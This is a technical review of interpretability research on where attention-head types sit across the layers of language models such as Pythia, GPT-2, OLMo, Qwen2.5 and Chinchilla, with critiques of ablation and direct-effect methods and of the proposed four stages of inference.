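*Spectral Probe-Circuits* includes three models with 16 layers each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. The strongest previous-token head is in layer 3 of Pythia 1B (relative depth 0.20), layer 8 of OLMoE (0.53) and layer 11 of OLMo 1B (0.73). Because all three models have 16 layers, the number of layers cannot explain these differences.

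Some of the spread comes from picking a single head to represent the type. In OLMo 1B, the most selective previous-token head is near the end of the model, but the next three are in layers 0, 1 and 0. The paper reports that previous-token heads are concentrated in layers 0 to 3 across the three models.

Induction heads rely on previous-token heads in earlier layers, which helps to show which previous-token heads matter for induction. In OLMo 1B, three induction heads score above the paper's cut-off, in layers 2, 4 and 12. The previous-token head in layer 11 can supply only the one in layer 12. The heads in layers 2 and 4 have the highest induction selectivity in the model and must depend on something earlier, most likely the weaker previous-token heads in layers 0 and 1.

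Ablation supports the dependence, but more convincingly in Pythia 1B than in OLMo 1B. The test contained 2,000 sequences with a repeated token. In Pythia 1B, removing eight previous-token heads reduced correct completions from 4.05% to zero, while removing random heads from the same layers did not reduce them. Removing nine previous-token heads from OLMo 1B also reduced correct completions to zero, but from a baseline of 1%, or about 20 sequences.

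The random seed used in training can also change where heads end up. The same paper reports six training runs of one 8-layer architecture on simple stories, with occasional passages that state a secret code and later ask for it. In one run, the four heads that the method linked to retrieving the code were all in layer 0 (relative depth 0). In the other five runs, the linked heads were in layers 5 to 7 (relative depth 0.71 to 1).

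This result does not carry over directly to induction heads, because the codes came from a fixed list of 512 words and a head in layer 0 could learn to recognize them without a previous-token head. The early and late solutions were also not fully separate. In one of the runs with late heads, accuracy fell from 0.53 to 0.27 when the researchers removed those heads, and to 0.25 when they removed the four layer-0 heads from the first run instead. Still, the experiment is a reason for caution about all the single-run models here, because nobody knows how far their induction heads would move if they were retrained.

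### Does the type of attention decide the position?

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that a model's attention design affects its circuits more than the model's size does. The study compares three Pythia models with three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. In Pythia, each head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values.

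On random repeated tokens, the heads with high induction scores in Qwen2.5-1.5B cluster around layers 14 to 20 of 28. Qwen2.5-7B also has 28 layers and shows a similar concentration. Pythia 160M has one dominant induction head, in layer 8 of 12. In Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B, which have 24 and 32 layers, high scores are scattered across the layers, and none clearly dominates.

The comparison cannot show whether grouped-query attention causes the contrast, because Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says that isolating the effect would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

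The paper's head-removal counts may also not be comparable between Pythia and Qwen2.5. Venkatesh needed 22 and 28 removals to do 80% of the possible damage to induction in the two larger Pythias, but only 2 to 6 in Qwen2.5. In these Qwen2.5 models, six or seven heads share each set of keys and values, and Venkatesh notes that ablating one set disables every head that uses it. One removal in Qwen2.5 may therefore do as much as six or seven in Pythia.

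Removing heads also leads to a different conclusion about position. When Venkatesh ablated heads on the indirect-object task, the most damaging one in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B was in layer 0. Factual recall also depended heavily on layer 0, where removing all the heads reduced accuracy by 97% and 93% in the two models. Venkatesh interprets this as each task's circuit collapsing into a bottleneck in the first layer.

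A simpler explanation is that layer 0 does work that nearly every task needs. The model failed two very different tasks when heads were removed there, and the controls removed heads from other layers, so they don't rule this out. Measuring the loss on ordinary text can help separate the two explanations. In the small story model in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removing four code-retrieval heads from layer 0 reduced accuracy on the code task from 0.84 to 0.15 but raised the loss on ordinary text only from 1.71 to 1.82. Removing all 16 heads in the layer raised that loss to 3.96, so the four heads were fairly specific to the task but the layer as a whole was not. Venkatesh's layer-0 results would need the same check before they could locate a task-specific head.

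In Pythia models with 12, 24 and 32 layers, the most important head for the indirect-object task is in layer 8, 12 and 16 respectively. The study also describes this as the head moving deeper as the model grows, which is true of the layer number, but its relative depth falls from 0.73 to 0.52 and then stays there.

*Through the Bottleneck* examines a 24-layer model that derives the keys and values of all heads in a layer mainly from one short, compressed vector. All five of the model's induction heads are in layer 12. The researchers suggest that sharing this vector makes induction heads more likely to form in the same layer.

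These heads' induction scores are modest, between 0.19 and 0.25, but they were measured on children's stories instead of random tokens. No other layer had a comparable signal, so the clustering is unlikely to be an accident of the cut-off. The explanation for the clustering is weaker, since the study had one training run and no matched model with ordinary attention. Ordinary attention can also produce a similar pattern. In a 12-layer GPT-2-style model trained on web text, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* found four of the five induction heads in layer 8 and the fifth in layer 7.

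The text of *Through the Bottleneck* places the compressed model's previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5, but the three highest-scoring ones are in layers 3 (0.97), 10 (0.95) and 2 (0.95). All three come before layer 12, so any of them could supply its induction heads.

### Training data can move the peak

The studies so far compared models that differed in many ways. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, kept the architecture and the amount of computation fixed and changed the training data. They trained models with 0.13 billion parameters (12 layers), 0.5 billion (30 layers) and 1 billion (30 layers). They trained some only on natural text, and others also on short snippets in which a sequence of 20 random tokens is followed by the same sequence, either in the original order or reversed. The snippets were frequent at first and gradually decreased to none by the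 end of training.

The researchers plotted the induction score of the best head in each layer, averaged over three runs. In the versions trained with the snippets, induction heads appeared about three layers earlier in the smallest model (0.27 of its depth) and about two layers earlier in the middle one (0.07). The order reversed in the largest model, where the version trained only on natural text was the first to show clear peaks, around layers 10 and 11.

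The two larger models both have 30 layers, so depth cannot explain why the effect changed direction between them, or how widely induction spread through the models trained on natural text. Sabry and Belz selected one head per layer and counted those with a positive score, finding 3 in the 12-layer model, 7 in the middle model and 12 in the largest. The first two counts are both about a quarter of the layers, as proportional placement would suggest, but the third is 40%.

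Peak scores were close to 1 in the two smaller models but well below 0.5 in the largest. Sabry and Belz suggest that a wider model spreads copying over more heads. Averaging over runs could also produce this pattern. For example, if each of three runs had a perfect induction head in a different layer and nothing comparable elsewhere, the average would be about 0.33 in each of those layers. Scores from the separate runs would distinguish the two explanations.

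The earlier induction heads were not more useful. Sabry and Belz removed the best induction head from every layer and tested the models on 19 simple tasks, such as picking an item from a list. Scores fell by 15–23% in the models trained only on natural text and by 5–15% in those that had seen the forward-copying snippets. The researchers did not exclude function-vector heads from removal, so some of the drop may come from heads that belong to both types.

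### The positions side by side

The table gives each layer with its relative depth in brackets. The entries are based on different scores and cut-offs, and some describe one head while others describe a range.

| Model | Layers | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer, no MLPs | 2 | 0 (0.00) | 1 (1.00) | *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 2–6 (0.18–0.55) | 5–11 (0.45–1.00) | *The Anxiety of Influence* |
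| GPT-2-style, web text | 12 | strongest 6 (0.55) | 7–8 (0.64–0.73) | *Spectral Probe-Circuits* |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | strongest 3 (0.27) | 5 and 8 (0.45, 0.73) | *Spectral Probe-Circuits* |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | strongest 3 (0.20) | 4–7 (0.27–0.47) | *Spectral Probe-Circuits* |
| OLMo 1B | 16 | strongest 11 (0.73) | 2, 4 and 12 (0.13, 0.27, 0.80) | *Spectral Probe-Circuits* |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 16 | strongest 8 (0.53) | 5–12 (0.33–0.80) | *Spectral Probe-Circuits* |
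| Pythia 410M | 24 | strongest 5 (0.22) | strongest 8 (0.35) | *Spectral Probe-Circuits* |
| Compressed attention | 24 | strongest 3 (0.13) | 12 (0.52) | *Through the Bottleneck* |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | – | 14–20 (0.52–0.74) | Venkatesh |
| 1B model, natural text only | 30 | – | first peaks 10–11 (0.34–0.38) | Sabry and Belz |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | – | example 12 (0.39) | *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* |
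| Llama 2 7B | 32 | – | examples: token 11 (0.35), concept 13 (0.42) | Feucht and colleagues |
| Unnamed model | 40 | – | examples 7 and 21 (0.18, 0.54) | *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | – | example 21 (0.45) | *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* |

The induction column is only weak evidence that induction heads move towards the front as models get deeper. The highest relative depths are in models with 16 layers or fewer, but the column has only hand-picked examples for the deepest models, and the model family changes from row to row. Comparisons within a family are more informative, and the two available ones give conflicting results.

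In Venkatesh's map of scores, the strongest induction head in the 12-layer Pythia model is in layer 8. The strongest in the 24-layer Pythia 410M is also in layer 8, as expected if the head kept a fixed distance from the start of the model. Proportional placement would have put it in layer 17. However, Pythia 410M has 11 heads above the cut-off, and its strongest is much less selective than the best head in the GPT-2-style model, so a single head represents the type less well in Pythia 410M.

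In GPT-2, induction heads instead seem to start at a depth proportional to the number of layers. They start at layer 5 in the 12-layer version, and the same relative depth in the 48-layer version is layer 21, where Lieberum's example sits. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose that head as a clear illustration and did not present it as the first or the average one. He also observed that candidates mostly start around the middle of the model, which fits but is too imprecise to distinguish layer 21 from, say, layer 17.

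In the 12- and 24-layer Pythia models, the positions of previous-token heads already fell between the predictions of the two hypotheses. In the 16-layer Pythia 1B, the strongest previous-token head is in layer 3, the same layer as in the 12-layer model. Proportional placement would predict layer 4. Pythia 1B has more parameters than Pythia 410M but fewer layers, and its strongest previous-token head is in an earlier layer, so the layer number does not simply rise with parameter count.

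The two hypotheses' predictions differ by at most three layers across the three Pythia models, but the strongest previous-token heads in the three 16-layer models are up to eight layers apart. A decisive test would need several training runs of one family at different depths, with the width and data held fixed. Models that researchers deepen by copying or looping layers come closer to such a test than any comparison between families.

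## Do the heads that write or suppress the answer always come late?

Previous-token and induction heads mostly prepare information for later heads. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, the heads that use this information to write the answer, and the heads that suppress the answer, are all in the last three layers. The pattern is weaker in deeper models. GPT-2 medium has such heads from layer 14 of 24 onwards. In Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 80 layers, the head that contributes most directly to multiple-choice answers is in the middle of the stack. Researchers tend to find these heads with a method that favours late layers, which may explain part of the original pattern.

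### How a head raises or lowers a score

Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the model's output scores (its logits) are a sum too. Let $x_0$ be the vector with which the last token enters the model, $f_c$ the output of component $c$ at that position, $W_U$ the output map, and $r$ the scale by which the final normalization divides. In a form close to the one that Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) use in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, the scores are

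$$\text{scores} = \frac{1}{r}\, W_U \Big( x_0 + \sum_c f_c \Big)$$

The term for a single head, $W_U f_h / r$, is that head's direct effect. It leaves out any effect the head has through later layers.

Suppose a head puts all its attention on an earlier token $t$, whose stream is $x_t$. The head then writes $W_O W_V x_t$ at the last position, and the score of $t$ itself changes by

$$\frac{1}{r}\, u_t^\top W_O W_V\, x_t$$

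where $u_t$ is the row of the output map that belongs to $t$. For a mover head this number is positive, and for a suppression head it is negative. Two heads can therefore have the same attention pattern and opposite effects. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its odds against any other token by about 7.4, and subtracting 2 divides them by the same factor.

### The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small

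Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (relative depth 0.91) is one of the two negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that on ordinary web text, the head mostly attends to previous appearances of tokens that earlier layers already predict, and lowers those tokens' scores.

After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". The word's presence in the text and its prediction by earlier layers both matter. If "love" were in the text but not predicted, the head would probably attend to it only weakly.

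The head's weights fit this account. McDougall and colleagues took each token in the vocabulary and computed what the head would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own score was among the ten that fell most. They tested attention by giving the head a query representing a confident prediction of one token and keys for every token in the vocabulary. The predicted token's key scored highest for 95.7% of tokens. A head that simply matched identical tokens might also have passed this test, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce output scores. But the match was much weaker when the query was the token's input representation.

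To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers stripped out everything else. At each position they kept the head's output only from the 5% of context tokens that the model most strongly predicted there. From each of those they kept only the part that lowered the token's own score, and they replaced the rest with averages. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average KL divergence from the original model after this treatment, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ the divergence after averaging away the head's whole direct effect, the share explained is

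$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

Restricting only where the head attends preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part must lie in what the head writes. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that their account also doesn't explain how strongly the head acts in a given context.

Copy suppression acts on an existing prediction, which is a reason for a suppression head to come after a copying head. But as with induction, this only sets a minimum layer. In GPT-2 small, the other clear case of a suppression head is 11.10, in the last layer. A weaker case, 8.10 (0.73), also spreads the model's probability over more tokens and is one of the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit.

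The mechanism also partly explains why removing all three name movers from that circuit barely changed the result. Without the movers, "Mary" has a lower score, so heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to these two heads. The backup heads compensate differently, by attending to a name more when the movers are gone than when the movers are copying it.

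A head can oppose a copying head without coming after it. In a small transformer that sorts lists, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a suppressing head that attends to the same tokens as the copying head and works in parallel with it. Because this head doesn't receive the copying head's output, it can't respond to a prediction as head 10.7 does, and instead makes small adjustments to the result. The two heads share a name, but only head 10.7 needs an earlier prediction to act on.

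### The same circuit in a model twice as deep

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the indirect-object analysis on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers to GPT-2 small's 12. Using nearly the same procedure, they found all the same kinds of head. The main movers are 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15, at relative depths from 0.61 to 0.83.

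Neither placement hypothesis predicts this range. GPT-2 small's name movers are in layers 9 and 10. In GPT-2 medium, they would be in layers 19 to 21 if they kept the same relative depth, and in layers 21 and 22 if they kept the same distance from the end. Only the last of GPT-2 medium's six movers is in layer 19 or later. GPT-2 medium has more heads (384, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small), which may account for some of the early movers. The six are also not equally important.

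Which mover matters most depends on the task. Merullo and colleagues also gave the model a puzzle in which a list describes three coloured objects and a question asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 most important heads for each task, 25 were the same. But head 18.5 was much more important for names than for colours. Head 15.14 contributed most for colours, accounting for 28% of the difference in score between the right colour and the alternative. The most important mover is therefore at a depth of 0.78 in the names task and 0.65 in the colour task.

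A third task, completing "The capital of France is", widens the range in the other direction. Heads in layers 14 to 21 attend to the country and raise the score of its capital. They include 19.15, which also copies names and colours, and 21.12, which is at a relative depth of 0.91. The capital is not in the text, so some of these heads do more than copy.

The model's suppression head, 19.1 (0.83), is also earlier than either hypothesis predicts from GPT-2 small. It attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's score, which helps the model, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the right answer's score. Measured by path patching, it is the most important head on the names task.

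On the colours task, head 19.1 is nearly idle and gives most of its attention to the first token of the prompt. When Merullo and colleagues forced it to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 78.1%. When they also did this to the three inhibition heads, accuracy reached 93.7%. Head 19.1 can evidently suppress colours as well as names, but it doesn't attend to the right tokens by itself.

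One of those inhibition heads, 12.3, also lowers the score of whatever it attends to. This direct effect is modest, and the head works mainly through the mover heads, but it sits at a relative depth of 0.52, so suppression can begin in the middle of the model.

### Roles that outlast their heads in Pythia

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used saved copies of the Pythia models to follow circuits over 300 billion tokens of training. The broad solution to the indirect-object task stayed the same in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Mover and suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect of all heads, and inhibition heads guided the movers. Duplicate-token heads were present in all but the smallest of these models.

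This is good evidence that the roles recur across model sizes, but it isn't evidence about their depth. The researchers measured what share of an effect each class of head accounts for, and that share can stay high at any depth.

In the 12-layer Pythia 160M, individual heads gained and lost roles during training while performance held steady. Head 4.6 acquired name-mover behaviour at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly lost it at 30 billion. Its relative depth is 0.36, far earlier than any name mover in GPT-2 small. However, the name-mover score measures what a head in the circuit would copy if it attended to a name. A head could score well by copying names for later heads to use, so head 4.6 may never have written the answer itself.

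As in GPT-2 medium, the suppression heads in Pythia help on this task by making the repeated name less likely. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in Pythia, though it was weaker than in GPT-2. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a dip during training in which models do worse than chance on prompts with a repeated name, and explained it by copying developing before suppression. The detailed evidence covers Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B, and parts of the explanation extend to GPT-2 and OLMo.

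That order describes when heads form during training, and a head that forms later can be in any layer. The same paper reports that, in five Pythia sizes, performance at the bottom of the dip improved when the first MLP's output was replaced with its output on a prompt without the repetition. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in Pythia, so the first MLP processes each token separately and cannot detect whether a name has occurred before. The result therefore does not show that layer 0 detects repeated names. The replacement most likely works because it gives later layers a different name at that position, so they no longer find a match.

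### An answer-writing head halfway up an 80-layer model

Lieberum and colleagues examined Chinchilla on multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. The versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter about as often as chance, while the 70-billion version scored 68%. In the largest version, the researchers computed the direct effect of every head and MLP on the correct letter. Of the 5,200 components, 45, 32 of them heads, accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect.

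Some of these are "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy its letter. That makes them movers by the definition used here. One of them, L40 H62, has the largest direct effect of any head in the model. Its relative depth is about 0.5, whether Chinchilla's layers are counted from 0 or from 1. A head at the same relative depth as GPT-2 small's name movers would be in layers 65 to 72, and one at the same distance from the end would be in layer 77 or 78.

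This comparison shows that a head can write the answer when half the model's layers remain. It does not establish a trend with depth, because the task and the architecture both differ from those in the GPT-2 studies. It is less clear what the remaining layers do, though Lieberum and colleagues found "amplification" heads late in the network that seem to strengthen information already in the residual stream.

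### Direct effect and total effect

To measure a head's total effect, researchers replace its output and let every later layer respond. Suppose a mover head adds 3 to the score of "Mary", and a suppression head responds by subtracting 1. The mover's direct effect is 3 and its total effect is 2.

In Chinchilla, components' direct and total effects often disagreed. Lieberum and colleagues replaced a component's output with its output on a question with a different correct letter, then recorded how much that letter's score rose. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers suggest that later layers may weaken scores that are too high, but they did not test this.

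Head L24 H18, at a relative depth of 0.30, had the opposite profile, with a small direct effect on the answer but one of the largest total effects of any head in the model. It attends to the text of the correct answer and brings information about it to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries.

Total effects are harder to use than this example suggests. They varied widely between prompts. Head L30 H26, for example, had a median total effect of zero but a large effect on some questions. When the right answer was B, nearly all of the 45 components had negative total effects, and the researchers could not explain why. They considered using total effect to filter out components whose contributions later layers cancel, but dropped the idea.

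### Does the search find late heads because it looks for them?

Circuit studies usually work backwards from the output and label the first heads they find as movers or suppression heads. This search favours late layers in several ways.

An early head has more routes to the output than a late one. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 11 can affect the output scores only directly or through one MLP, so its direct and total effects are nearly the same. A head in layer 0 can also act through 132 later heads and 12 MLPs. If most of its effect goes through them, a search based on direct effect will miss it.

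Direct effect also relies on the output map, so it can miss information in middle layers just as the logit lens does. If a head in layer 10 of 24 copies "Mary" in a form the output map can't decode, and an MLP in layer 15 converts it into one it can, the direct effect is attributed to the MLP.

The size of what each layer writes also affects how heads rank. Lieberum and colleagues note that the last few layers of Chinchilla contribute most of the final stream's magnitude. For the same direction, a longer vector changes the score more, so a late head can outrank an earlier one whose output is just as well aligned with the answer.

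The bias is stronger in some studies than in others. The GPT-2 analyses held the other heads fixed but let later MLPs respond to the change, so a middle-layer head's measured effect includes what those MLPs do with its output. This does not explain why GPT-2 medium's movers come earlier than GPT-2 small's, because both studies used this method. Chinchilla's strongest head is more informative, because Lieberum and colleagues ranked components by strict direct effect. That should lower the rank of a head in layer 40, but it still came first among the heads.

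### Heads that researchers find in other ways

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". These heads write an answer based on a token they attend to, rather than an exact copy of it. The test uses only the model's weights. It passes a token through the first MLP, the head and the output map, and checks whether the next item gets a higher score than any other item of its kind. A successor head must pass for more than half of the tokens, which come from lists of numbers, days, months and letters.

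The test result doesn't depend on the size of a head's output or on the head's importance on any particular prompt. In the 24-layer Pythia 1.4B, the best successor head is in layer 12, at a relative depth of 0.52. The test relies on the output map, so it would miss a head whose output needs converting. It may also score late heads too low, because they read a stream that many layers have altered since the first MLP.

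Tigges and colleagues found the same function at two depths in one model. For most of training, the main successor head in Pythia 160M was 5.9 (0.45). Late in training, it lost the behaviour, while 11.0, in the last layer, showed more of it. The mean depth of successor heads would have moved from the middle of the model towards the end, even though the architecture and training data stayed the same.

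Retrieval heads offer a test that avoids the output map altogether. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced them as the heads with which a model finds a short passage, the "needle", in a long text and repeats it. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) sets out the method, a head retrieves a token if it attends to that token more than to any other at the moment when the model generates it. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ retrieves and $k$ the needle, the score for one test is the share of the needle that the head covers:

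$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

This score doesn't depend on how close a head is to the output. An induction head should score well, since once the model has repeated the first words of the needle, it only has to continue an earlier sequence. Induction heads sit in the middle of many models, so there is no reason to expect high-scoring retrieval heads only near the end. The score's weakness is that a head can score well by attending to the right token while other heads do the copying. The 2024 paper also found that chat-tuned and long-context versions of a model use the same retrieval heads as the original, so later tuning is unlikely to change their depth.

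The positions below come from different selection methods, and the last column matters as much as the depths.

| Model | Layers | Type of head | Layer (relative depth) | How researchers selected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | Name movers | 9–10 (0.82–0.91) | Effect on output, other heads fixed |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | Copy suppression | 10, 11 (0.91, 1.00) | Effect on output, then weights |
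| GPT-2 medium | 24 | Movers | 14–19 (0.61–0.83) | Effect on output, other heads fixed |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | Suppression | 19 (0.83) | Effect on output, other heads fixed |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | Name mover, for part of training | 4 (0.36) | Copying score within the circuit |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | Successor | 5, later 11 (0.45, 1.00) | Weights, within the circuit |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | Successor | 12 (0.52) | Weights |
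| Chinchilla 70B | 80 | Correct letter | 40 (about 0.5) | Direct effect |

Both heads in the table at depths below 0.5 were found by searches that did not rank heads by direct effect. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are so few heads and the tasks differ so much.

### A fairer way to locate them

Ranking heads by total effect would replace one bias with another. An early head that helps detect a repeated name can change the answer substantially without copying anything, as L24 H18 does in Chinchilla. The measurement has to separate heads that carry the answer's identity from heads that help choose it.

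One way to test this is to run the indirect-object sentence with "Alice" in place of "Mary", take a single head's output at the last token, and insert it into the run with "Mary". We then recompute all later layers and measure how much the score of "Alice" rises. A mover head should raise the score whatever layer it is in, even if an MLP has to convert its output first. A head that only signals which position to avoid should not raise it, because the positions are the same in both sentences. A suppression head should lower the score, but testing this would need a prompt in which the model already predicts "Alice".

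Two further checks would deal with the remaining biases. Dividing the direct effect by the lengths of the vectors involved gives

$$\frac{u_t^\top f_h}{\lVert u_t \rVert\, \lVert f_h \rVert}$$

which removes the advantage of late heads that simply write more. Comparing each head with random heads from its own layer would show whether it stands out there or merely belongs to a layer with large effects.

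Feucht and colleagues' token-copying score is close to the name-swapping test, and the heads it picked out were still more common in late layers. So the tendency for these heads to come late probably does not result only from ranking them by direct effect. To tell whether the late heads stay the same distance from the output as models get deeper, researchers would need to run the same test on models of several depths from one family.

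## What are the four proposed stages of inference, and what supports them?

Each layer contains an MLP as well as attention heads, so a full account of depth has to cover both. In 2024, Lad and colleagues proposed one that divides a model's depth into four stages: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. They have good evidence that several measurements change with depth in a similar way across many models. The evidence that these changes mark four distinct stages is weaker, and they do not assign induction, mover or suppression heads to any stage.

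| Stage | Proposed work | Main observational evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Early layers attend most to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Works out meaning from context | Word senses are easiest to read mid-model |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Logit-lens predictions approach the final one, and prediction neurons appear |
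| Residual sharpening | Removes leftover features and settles the prediction | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

The revised paper of June 2025 covers 16 models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Microsoft's Phi, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The models have 12 to 48 layers and 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most measurements are averages over text from the Pile, a large public dataset.

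### Where the idea came from

The term "detokenization" comes from *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022). According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025), the 2022 paper found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" even though the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian". Later studies found neurons for other compound words and showed that a single vector in a middle layer can contain enough information to recover all the tokens of a word.

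Researchers had also studied BERT, a 2018 Google language model, layer by layer, and found that it kept most of its performance after they removed many neurons or whole layers. This fits a view called iterative inference, in which each layer slightly improves the same running prediction. Circuit studies suggest instead that particular components have particular jobs. To reconcile the two views, Lad and colleagues proposed that neighbouring layers do similar work, but the kind of work changes with depth.

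The first step was to compare layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, groups of adjacent layers had similar representations. Adjacent layers should be similar anyway, because each one only adds to the residual stream it receives. These groups suggest some structure across depth, but they do not establish that there are four stages.

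### Joining tokens into words

If early layers combine the pieces of words, their heads should attend mainly to nearby tokens. Lad and colleagues measured how much attention each layer gives to the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, averaged over all heads and positions. Attention was strongly concentrated on nearby tokens in early layers and became less so with depth.

This result does not show that the early heads are joining words, because a previous-token head that serves an induction head would raise the average just as much. Part of the later decline may also come from heads that are doing little. Such heads often put most of their attention on the first token of the text, leaving less for nearby tokens. Head 19.1 of GPT-2 medium does this on the coloured-objects task.

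Subjoiner heads, which link the tokens of a single word, provide more specific evidence. Lad and colleagues built inputs of 16 tokens, some of which ended in a four-token word such as "refurbishments" or "circumnavigate". In layer 2 of the 32-layer Pythia 2.8B (relative depth 0.06), head 5 attends from the word's last token most strongly to its first token, and less to the tokens in between. This pattern does not appear in inputs without a long word, so the head's attention depends on word boundaries, unlike that of a previous-token head.

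Kamoda and colleagues looked for detokenization in the weights of GPT-2 small, without running the model on any text. They studied the first attention layer, where each position's vector is still just a token vector $e$ plus a position vector $p$. For one head, the score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is, apart from constants that do not affect the result,

$$\frac{(e_i + p_i)^\top W (e_j + p_j)}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top (e_j + p_j)}{\sigma_j}$$

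Here $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices, $b$ comes from the bias in its queries, and $\sigma$ is the scale that normalization divides by. Multiplying this out gives six terms. The term $e_i^\top W e_j / \sigma_i\sigma_j$ compares the two tokens themselves, so the researchers could calculate it for every pair of GPT-2's 50,257 vocabulary tokens.

When the current token is "iens", this term in head 7 is largest for the earlier token "sap" and second largest for "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the same head gives high scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Kamoda and colleagues tested all tokens by measuring how well each head's scores identified the tokens that often come just before the current one in web text. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Head 7 averaged 0.88, head 11 averaged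 0.81, and the lowest of the 12 heads averaged 0.29.

Head 1 scored only 0.40. It gives its highest scores to pairs of identical tokens, which doesn't help join "sap" to "iens" but is how a duplicate-token head works. Wang and colleagues had already labelled it a duplicate-token head in the indirect-object circuit after observing it on real sentences, so the two methods agree.

Joining the pieces of a word also requires attention to nearby tokens. The terms that depend only on position supply this, because together they favour nearby tokens. On real web text, head 7's attention at position 500 followed the pattern predicted from the weights.

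The AUROC test gives credit for any frequent pair, including pairs such as "of the" that aren't words, so a high score does not prove that a head specializes in joining tokens into words. The analysis covers only where heads attend, not what they write, and Kamoda and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain how the model avoids joining a complete word to its neighbour. Separating tokens from positions also depends on GPT-2's learned position vectors, which many newer models lack.

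### Is the first layer part of the embedding?

Skipping the first layer (layer 0) ruins the output of every model that Lad and colleagues tested. They conclude that this layer is an extension of the embedding, the lookup table that turns tokens into vectors. In the revised paper, they also state that this layer depends only on the current token.

That statement is wrong for most of their models. In GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, which make up nine of the 16 models, attention runs before the MLP, so the MLP in layer 0 also receives information that the heads have moved from earlier positions. For example, Kamoda and colleagues' head 7 in layer 0 attends from "iens" back to "sap".

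The 2024 version made the narrower, correct claim that the first MLP depends only on the current token in models that run attention and the MLP in parallel, such as Pythia and Phi. The attention heads in that layer still attend to earlier tokens.

The difference affects how early a model can detokenize. In GPT-2, a head in layer 0 can bring "Libert" to the position of "arian", and a neuron in the same layer can respond to the combination. In Pythia, the neuron would have to be in layer 1 or later. Any block of layers that joins tokens into words may therefore need one more layer in Pythia. An extra layer matters little in a 32-layer model, but it is 4% of a 24-layer model.

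### Meaning in the middle layers

The second stage is supposed to build features of the text that help predict what comes next. Lad and colleagues tested this with the Word-in-Context (WiC) dataset, which contains pairs of sentences that share a word. The task is to decide whether the word means the same thing in both. For example, "bank" has different senses in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". At each layer, Lad and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the model's vectors for the word.

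Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then declined in every family. The differences are small. In the five models that the paper plots together, accuracy stays between about 0.5, which is chance level, and a little over 0.6. One reason may be that these models process text from left to right, so the vector for "bank" lacks, at every layer, any clue to its meaning that comes later in the sentence.

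The probes show where a linear classifier can read the word's sense most easily, but not whether the model uses that information or builds it in the layers just before the peak. The later decline could mean that the model loses the information, or only that it stores it in a form that a linear probe reads less well.

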